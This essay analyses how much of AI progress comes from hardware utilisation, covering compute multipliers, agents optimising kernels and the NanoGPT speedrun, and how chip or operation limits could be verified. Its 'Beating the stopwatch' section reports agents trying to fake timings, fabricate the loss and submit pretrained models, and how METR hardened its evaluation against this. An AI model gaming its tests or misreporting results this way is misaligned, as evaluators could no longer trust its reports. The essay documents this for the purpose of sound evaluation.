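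Between 2024 and 2026, the competitors made training roughly 30 times as fast. Nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer operations. Everything else, including better utilisation and lower precision, contributed a factor of about 1.1. AI models estimated the operation counts from the logs, so the 1.1 is approximate. In a separate contest for a model of about 350 million parameters, the gap between operations saved and time saved was larger.

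The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mentions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that upgrading PyTorch, the software library the competitors use, made training 9% faster in 2024. That upgrade could account for almost all of the factor of 1.1.

There are two reasons to expect a small gain here. The starting code was already well tuned, with fused kernels and FlashAttention. The contest also uses a single server and takes minutes, so it leaves out slow networks, hardware failures and waiting for other jobs, which cause many of the losses on large clusters.

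The factor of 1.1 is also a net figure. A new training method may need fewer operations but run less efficiently at first, as mixture-of-experts models often do. If such a method lowers MFU by 20% and engineers then recover the loss, recorded utilisation is unchanged, even though the method would have been less useful without their work.

### From GPT-2 to its cheap copies

Utilisation may have improved more before 2024. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for an estimated $43,000 to $50,000. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched its performance for $672, a cost reduction by a factor of 64 to 74.

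One way to explain the fall is to assume that hardware became ten times cheaper per operation and that better data and training choices cut the number of operations needed by a factor of three. Dividing the fall by both factors leaves 2.1 to 2.5, or about 2.25, for better utilisation.

This may be too low, because the tenfold hardware gain is based on an H100 doing 1,979 trillion operations per second. That is the sparse rate for 16-bit arithmetic, and ordinary training does not reach it. At the dense rate of 989 trillion, hardware improved only about 5.5-fold, and the factor left for utilisation rises to between 3.9 and 4.5. That range would fit an increase in MFU from 10% to about 40%.

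Other errors could make the result too high or too low. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training data. If the true number was twice the one used in the calculation, the number of operations would have fallen sixfold instead of threefold, and the gain from utilisation would be half as large. The prices are uncertain too. The calculation is therefore compatible with anything from almost no gain to a large one.

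Byrnes makes a similar estimate for nanochat, a more recent project by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than the original cost. He suggests this split:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Running the computation better | 2.5× |

The last factor accounts for 14% of the saving on the logarithmic measure. Byrnes's factors are guesses chosen to be consistent with the total, so they are weak evidence for any one factor. Still, his figure of 2.5 is close to the first estimate above, and both are small compared with the total saving.

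### Compute multipliers and the ceiling

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts efficiency gains of this kind as part of a much faster trend. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he uses "compute multiplier" for an innovation that lets a developer reach the same result for less money, such as a better model architecture or a more efficient way of running the model on its hardware. A multiplier of two cuts the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei guessed that such innovations together multiplied efficiency by about 4 each year, compared with 1.68 in an estimate his team published in 2020.

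Byrnes objects that hardware-specific work can only improve efficiency so far, because MFU cannot exceed 100% and a number takes up at least one bit. On fixed hardware, he thinks engineers might make a hasty first version 20 times as fast, or a version that has already had some months of work three times as fast, before progress has to slow down. He adds that new chips and larger clusters then create new inefficiencies, so engineers must keep working just to maintain the same efficiency.

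Byrnes's 20-fold figure compares early and late software on the same chips. Early versions can be very poor, as AMD's 110-fold gain with DeepSeek V4 in 26 days shows. The published MFUs in the table vary less, with the best less than three times the worst, because they come from finished systems on different chips.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. In his example, a company with an MFU of 60% buys more chips, and communication problems lower its MFU to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The table adds chip numbers to the example.

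| Stage | Chips | MFU | Output, in chips at peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cluster | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| New cluster before the repair work | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 |
| New cluster after the work | 30,000 | 60% | 18,000 |

The company's output has tripled. But if the engineers record a 1.5-fold compute multiplier and a forecaster multiplies it by the threefold growth in chips, the forecaster will estimate a 4.5-fold increase, having counted the recovery but not the earlier loss. If this happened every year, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 7.6 after five years (1.5⁵).

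There are two correct ways to do the calculation. One is to multiply the growth in chips by the net change in MFU, 3 × 1 = 3. The other is to include both the loss and the recovery, 3 × 0.67 × 1.5 = 3.

Lower precision creates the same problem. Suppose a new chip has twice the peak rate in 8-bit arithmetic, and engineers spend months making a model train well at 8 bits. Their gain is real, but a forecaster who uses the 8-bit peak rate has already counted it under hardware.

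It is unclear whether Amodei made this mistake. His definition works well for a company that wants to know how much a result costs. Double counting occurs only when someone multiplies his fourfold figure by growth in computing without subtracting the losses that growth causes. For example, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Multiplying that by Amodei's figure gives 16 times a year. If his figure includes a 1.5-fold recovery of those losses, the correct result is about 11 times.

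Byrnes also argues that Amodei's rate implies an improvement of at least 3,000 times over seven years, and that known innovations cannot explain so large a gain. This seems too harsh, because Amodei wrote that progress had probably sped up considerably since 2020. If the yearly rate rose steadily from 1.68 to 4 times over five years, the total would be about 120 times, which is still large but much easier to explain.

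Amodei's figure may also include new hardware, since he says the 2020 estimate left out both efficiency and hardware. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.3 a year and utilisation 1.1, better algorithms and data would need to contribute only a factor of 2.8 to reach his total of 4. Amodei has seen far more training runs than Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience of training language models, but Amodei gave no breakdown that others could check.

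### What would have happened without the work

The net change in MFU is a poor measure of what the engineers achieved. In the example of the growing cluster, the net change is zero, but without the engineers' work, output would have risen from 6,000 to only 12,000 instead of 18,000. Half of the increase therefore depended on their work.

Because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than peak compute rate, a bandwidth-bound computation that used 40% of the A100's peak would use only about 22% of the B200's with the same software. Software changes that restored it to 40% would nearly double the B200's output, but a table of MFUs would show no progress from the A100.

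The gains of MegaScale and FlashAttention-3 over earlier software on identical chips support this. But some of these gains overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total.

Nobody knows what MFU a run like Llama 4 would have had with the software of 2020. At GPT-3's 21%, Meta would have needed about 60,000 H100s instead of 32,000, and at 10% about 125,000. MFU could have been even lower, because software written for smaller clusters handles failures and slow links badly.

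Some runs were possible only because of these gains. Without FlashAttention, a layer with 64 heads would need about 2.2 TB to store all its attention scores for 131,072 tokens at once. Before-and-after comparisons of MFU leave out such runs because there is no earlier MFU to compare with.

Byrnes's argument and the counterfactual reply are therefore compatible. Forecasts of growth from chip numbers should assume a roughly constant MFU rather than add a separate yearly gain for utilisation. A company deciding whether to hire performance engineers should ask how far its MFU would fall without them. The counterfactual's weak point is that it depends on what companies would have done in place of the missing work. They might have bought chips with more memory bandwidth, used smaller clusters, or waited for NVIDIA to solve some of the problems.

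### Where studies of algorithms draw the line

Studies of algorithmic progress differ in whether they include utilisation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how many operations a model needs to reach a given performance. This measure excludes utilisation, because running the same operations faster does not change how many are needed. An earlier study estimated that the number fell 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

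They attribute most of the gain they can explain to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and to better choices of model and dataset size. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute. Better utilisation can therefore also contribute indirectly, because it makes larger runs affordable and so lets developers benefit more from the algorithms they already have.

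The switch from LSTMs to transformers was an algorithmic change that probably also improved utilisation. An LSTM has to process the tokens of a text one after another, whereas a transformer can process them in parallel during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A study that counts only operations leaves out this benefit.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) includes FlashAttention among its algorithmic advances. The paper's basic formula for training compute multiplies the active parameters by the number of training steps. FlashAttention changes neither, so it would bring no gain by this formula. Some of the paper's other estimates use running time or chip-hours, which also depend on utilisation.

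One of these estimates compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. Training Llama took 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times the 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3. Utilisation explains very little of the difference, because both runs had an MFU of about 40%. The models trained on similar numbers of tokens, but Llama needed about ten times as many operations per token.

### Falling prices for finished models

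Utilisation has improved more clearly for running models than for training them. But most evidence on the cost of running models comes from prices, which also depend on the models, the hardware and the seller's profit.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offered the best performance for their price. They then separated the causes:

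1. Anyone can run a model with published weights, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of serving it. The team used the price decline of these models to measure technical progress, and treated the faster decline of other models as the effect of competition.
2. They divided this technical progress by the improvement in hardware for the same money, about 1.3 times a year.
3. They called the rest algorithmic progress. It came to about 3 times a year.

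If the total decline were eightfold, these figures would leave a factor of about 2 for competition (8 / (1.3 × 3)).

The estimate is imprecise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.22 times a year for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It also criticises the estimate for covering only two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short time. The pace also depends on the level of performance. Across all models, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

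Other estimates of the total price decline vary even more. Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. That estimate used prices per token, which don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year.

The algorithmic part of Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown combines better models with better serving software. A smaller model of equal quality and a larger batch on the same chip both lower the price. Byrnes thinks most of the algorithmic part comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. This is plausible, since small models have improved quickly, but the price data cannot confirm it.

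Tests with a fixed model and chip isolate the effect of software, but their results vary too much to fill the gap. NVIDIA reported in October 2025 that software updates had cut the cost of running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports that in February 2026 NVIDIA claimed a gain of up to fivefold in four months on the GB200, for work that needs fast responses.

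Both are a vendor's best results on fairly new hardware, and they cannot be typical of a whole year, because a fivefold gain every two months would compound to more than 15,000-fold. On the older H200, SemiAnalysis found no gain from software for DeepSeek-R1 over the four months it tracked.

If better serving software contributed a factor of 1.5 a year on average, it would account for 37% of the threefold algorithmic gain on a logarithmic scale, and better models would account for the remaining factor of 2. No published breakdown establishes the real number, which probably changes from year to year as new chips and models come out.

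### Inference capacity and peak compute

Even with perfect software, a chip's peak rate would be a poor guide to how many users it can serve. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while their total 8-bit peak compute grew 2.6-fold.

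The estimate combines chip sales with an index of how many agent requests each type of chip can serve at once. In the standard workload, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier context in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result therefore depends heavily on memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the links between chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. The 90% range for the growth in capacity, which allows for uncertainty about sales, is a factor of 4.2 to 5.1.

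Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak compute. In Li's model, one GB300 can serve eight times as many requests as an H200, a much larger gap than the one between their 8-bit peak rates.

Capacity per unit of peak compute grew 1.8-fold (4.6 divided by 2.6), so the new chips can use more of their arithmetic during long conversations. This gain comes from hardware design, including support for lower precision, and none of it from better software. Adding a separate gain for the Blackwell chips' better memory to the 4.6-fold figure would also be double counting.

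The index describes what the chips could do and does not account for how mature their software is. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. If an H200 with mature software reaches 90% of its predicted throughput, the GB300's advantage over the H200 would be about 4.4 times instead of 8. Better software could recover much of the difference.

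Hardware is unlikely to provide another gain this large soon. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the total stock. Epoch AI's model predicts that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips will serve about 2.2 times as many requests as the GB300, compared with an eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

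## How far a fixed stock of chips can still be stretched

Better software can extract only a limited amount of extra work from chips that a developer already owns, because MFU cannot exceed 100% and the practical limit is lower. Raising MFU from 40%, a typical figure for the published training runs, to 70% would give 1.75 times as much useful work, but no published run on thousands of chips has come close to 70%.

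A whole fleet has more room because chips also sit idle between jobs. Suppose a company assigns 60% of its working chips to jobs, and those jobs have an average MFU of 35%. If it raises the first figure to 95% and the second to 60%, the gains multiply:

(95 / 60) × (60 / 35) = 1.58 × 1.71 = 2.7

Epoch AI estimates that the combined peak rate of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The last column shows how long growth at that pace would take to produce the same increase.

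| Improvement | Gain | Equivalent growth in chips |
|---|---|---|
| MFU from 40% to 55% | 1.4× | 4 months |
| MFU from 40% to 70% | 1.75× | 7 months |
| Allocation from 60% to 95%, MFU from 35% to 60% | 2.7× | 12.5 months |
| The same fleet with no waste at all | 4.8× | 20 months |

Even the third row, which would take years of work, would add about as much as one year of buying chips. After five years of such growth, it would account for only 17% of the total increase on a logarithmic scale.

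A developer still training in 16-bit arithmetic on H100s could gain up to another factor of two by switching to 8-bit. H100s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so a developer who wants to go down to 4-bit has to buy newer chips.

After that, a fixed stock of chips can yield more capability only through better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. One year of such progress would exceed the entire 2.7-fold gain. But developers achieved that pace while their compute for experiments was growing quickly, and progress might slow if their stock of chips stopped growing.

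### Why the gap reopens

Few developers will reach the ceiling and stay there, because new models bring new inefficiencies. Byrnes argues that new chips and larger clusters do the same. Even a developer with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to repeat much of the optimisation work. For example, a mixture-of-experts model needs different kernels and a different layout from a dense one, and software tuned for short prompts may handle long agent sessions badly.

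The speed of tuning therefore matters as well as its final result. Suppose a new chip starts at an MFU of 25%, engineers raise it steadily to 50% over a year, and the company then replaces the chip. Average MFU over the year is 37.5%. If AI agents could do the same tuning in three months, the average would be about 47%. The company would get 25% more useful work from its chips, even though the highest MFU would still be 50%.

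*CAKE* (2026) describes agents doing this kind of work. They rewrote a mixture-of-experts kernel from NVIDIA's Hopper generation for the B200, then made it 1.14 times as fast as their first correct version. The comparison does not include a finished kernel by human experts. On small matrix multiplications, the agents' kernel was on average 1.27 times as fast as the baseline but 6% slower for one size. After a second round of work, the kernel was 2% faster than the baseline at that size and 1.33 times as fast on average.

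### AI systems as performance engineers

The best-documented case at a large company is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google Cloud reports three gains in efficiency:

- A better rule for scheduling tasks in data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.
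- An important kernel in Gemini's training became 23% faster.
- The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

By Amdahl's law, the last two figures imply that the kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time, since a kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. The scheduling rule would free 7,000 chips in a fleet of a million, which is valuable for a single software change. But together these gains add only about 1.7% to the useful work of a training fleet, which is roughly how much the world's stock of chips grows in six days.

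Google's engineers had already spent years tuning these systems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, lists larger gains elsewhere. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Within Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for replacing data in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. It also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of TPUs.

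Meta uses a similar system to write kernels for several types of chip, including its own MTIA accelerators. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that these kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions they replaced. Attention in the small model Llama 3.1 8B became 4.6 times as fast, but the baseline was "vanilla" attention, which probably lacked FlashAttention's fusion. A 17-fold gain is possible only if the old kernel ran at no more than 6% of the speed the chip allowed, or if the new one does less work. Such results show that agents can quickly fix neglected code, which large companies have plenty of, but they are weak evidence of what agents could add to a well-tuned training run.

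People still do much of the preparation. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest entry for the B200 in which people set the goal, the tests and the rules for accepting a kernel, while agents searched for faster code. When the agents got stuck, the team switched between GPT and Claude models or had several agents debate the problem.

Anthropic's tests show how quickly models have improved. In one test, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Mythos 5 made the code 69.61 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo. This gain, too, depends on a slow starting point. Unless Mythos 5 also reduced the number of operations, the original code used at most 1.4% of the hardware's capacity. By September, recent models had passed the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company did not run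 those tests on Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026).

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because people have already made the training code very fast. Zhao, Magka and colleagues found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the best models in 2025 struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined the first 77 records in April 2026. Four of them credited an AI agent together with a person:

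- One improved the distributed training and part of the model's design.
- One combined the steps for calculating the loss into a single kernel.
- One improved how a kernel reads and writes memory.
- One changed the training schedule, and its agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

METR rated the ideas behind all four records as shallow or moderate rather than deep. Most of the recent human contributions were rated similarly, so four records are too few to show a difference between people and agents. METR also could not tell how much the human partners had guided the agents or how many attempts had failed.

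In July, METR published its own experiment with six models. Each worked alone for up to five days with 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 for tokens and chips. They started from the March record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no speedup that remained when METR repeated the measurements.

METR compared this with the cost of having people make the same progress. Based on interviews and an AI model's estimates, it calculated that each 1% would take about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 in wages. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it and a person would make equal progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

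| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon therefore depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of human effort. The agents' speed-up is better established, and it was small. METR thinks that its setup wasted many experiments, which made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, but that a cheaper setup would probably not have produced much larger gains.

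Little of the progress came from better utilisation. Opus 4.8's largest gain, of 0.6–0.8%, came from a shorter training schedule, which reduces the number of operations. GPT-5.5 did find one clear improvement in how the hardware runs. After studying how long each step took, it rewrote the data-loading code, which made training about 0.4% faster. The speedrun's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the agents' ideas.

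Newer models have done better. In August, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reported 153 runs by 18 models in a related contest to improve the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. In its best run, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the target, about twice as much as Opus 4.8 did. Prime Intellect warns that results vary a lot between runs, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether it compared models by time, experiments or tokens. The contest measures improvements in algorithms rather than in utilisation.

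METR tested Mythos 5.1 on a limited-budget version of the speedrun. In a statement Anthropic published, METR called the result markedly better than those of Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models on similar tasks.

METR's later investigation of Anthropic gives the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

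This suggests that better utilisation of large training runs was not the main cause either. If METR counts training compute in operations, a higher MFU would appear as faster growth in training compute. Agents could still have made experiments run faster, but better algorithms and quicker research seem more likely explanations.

### Beating the stopwatch

Agents trying to reduce a measured time will use any method that lowers it, including cheating. In early versions of METR's speedrun task, agents tried to report false times, fabricate the loss and submit an already trained model. METR responded by putting the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents could not change, and by checking that the model was untrained before starting the clock.

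Some tricks obey the rules but are useless outside the contest. Opus 4.8 stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer would reject both. He judges that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable in the official code, which leaves useful gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

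Random variation can produce false gains even without cheating. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the code. If none of them helped and chance typically shifted each measured time by 0.3%, the best would still look about 0.9% faster. METR therefore reran promising solutions more than 40 times, which reduces the random error in the average by a factor of over six.

Kernel tests have the same problem, and their results are ratios:

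speed-up = time of the old kernel / time of the new kernel

If the old kernel's time is measured 10% too high and the new kernel's 10% too low, two equally fast kernels show a speed-up of 1.22. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) warns that noise in the old kernel's time alone can change the measured speed-up considerably.

Models may also have memorised the answers. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 mentioned "known speedrun improvements" and applied them. METR did not use those runs as evidence. None of the models showed knowledge of records set after the March 2026 starting point.

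### Methods that need a cluster to test

Kernel optimisation suits AI agents because each test takes a fraction of a second and gives a clear score. The speedrun is almost as convenient, since running 650 variants once each on eight H100s takes about 124 chip-hours, or $250 at $2 per chip-hour. But testing 650 ways of dividing a large model across 10,000 chips, at ten minutes per test, would cost about $2.2 million.

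Smaller tests miss some of the problems that waste the most computing power. A test on one server would not have shown the random pauses that gradually lowered MFU in ByteDance's large run. METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks with frequent, objective feedback, but still below expert level when it had to rely on judgement. METR's later assessment of Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, again reports a large improvement on tasks with verifiable results. Agents may therefore improve kernels sooner than they improve the running of whole clusters.

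Barnett studied how much computing researchers need to develop more efficient methods. He listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original papers to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the combined peak rate of the chips.

| Method | Operations | Peak rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
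| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 0.1 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 | 2.6 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 | 51 |

ZeRO is an early form of fully sharded data parallelism. It gives mathematically the same result as ordinary training, so researchers did not have to train a whole model to check its quality and only had to run a few steps, though on many chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations for this reason.

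These figures understate the effort, because papers usually leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Barnett found that the peak computing rate of the hardware used to develop new methods rose 2.1-fold a year. If this continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

### Limits on chips and limits on operations

Governments that want to limit or monitor AI development can restrict the number of chips, the chip-hours in a training run, or the total operations in that run. Better utilisation affects each of these limits differently. The table assumes chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100.

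| Rule | MFU of 20% | MFU of 40% | MFU of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10,000 chips: operations possible in 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| At most 7 million chip-hours: operations possible | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations: time for 10,000 chips to reach it | 58 days | 29 days | 19 days |

A limit on chips or chip-hours allows more computation as MFU rises. It also allows more as chips get faster, unless it counts peak operations per second. A threshold on total operations stays the same, but a developer reaches it sooner.

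A country under export controls could offset the loss of up to 63% of its chips by making the rest 2.7 times as productive. It would not gain on rivals that improved as much, but scarcity gives it more reason to try, as DeepSeek's work on weakened H800s suggests. It can make this gain only once, while its rivals can keep adding chips.

Operation thresholds become less effective as better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given capability. If that number falls threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years from now could match one that takes 9 × 10²⁵ today. Over time, this matters more than gains in utilisation, and it weakens chip limits and operation thresholds equally.

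The effect of a limit on operations also depends on how officials count them. Barnett mentions that counters in the chips could enforce such a limit. These counters would include recomputed work, so a developer who avoided full recomputation could train a model on a third more tokens with the same allowance. Better utilisation can therefore slightly loosen even a limit on operations, unless the rule counts only the operations the model requires.

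The two kinds of limit would also affect efficiency research differently. Limiting operations to the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the innovations Barnett catalogued, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. But the ZeRO experiments would have been possible under almost any limit on operations, and impossible under a limit of eight H100s. Likewise, an hour of NVIDIA's test on 12,288 GB300s takes about 5 × 10²² operations, or 0.5% of a 10²⁵ threshold. A limit on chips therefore makes large-cluster methods harder to develop, though it also makes existing ones more valuable.

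The European Union's rules show that even an operation threshold can depend on utilisation in practice. The AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 let developers estimate this from their hardware:

training operations = chips × time × peak rate × average utilisation

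Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 29 days. At 30% utilisation, the estimate is 0.75 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. At 50%, it is 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The estimate must use the peak rate for the precision of the arithmetic and the average utilisation over the whole period, including pauses. Developers can instead calculate the operations from the model's size and the number of training tokens, without a utilisation figure. An official with both estimates could use one to check the other.

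Inspectors of an international agreement might have to rely on chip-hours alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which data centres record what their chips do and inspectors check part of the record, for example by repeating some of the work. The operator then has to show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

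The number of chip-hours a secret training run would need depends on the MFU it could achieve. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and inspectors cannot verify 5% of their time over 90 days, 10.8 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is enough for 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations at an MFU of 20%, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ at 40%. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations even at an MFU of 80%, inspectors would have to verify all but 1.6% of the time. If the chips could train in 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed, inspectors would have to verify all but 0.8%.

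Another proposal would keep utilisation low in forbidden training runs. Inspectors would let groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could still answer users, because text needs little bandwidth, but chips in a large training run would spend most of their time waiting for gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising. Methods such as DiLoCo, which exchange data hundreds of times less often, would make the bandwidth limit less effective, so it would have to become stricter as those methods improved.
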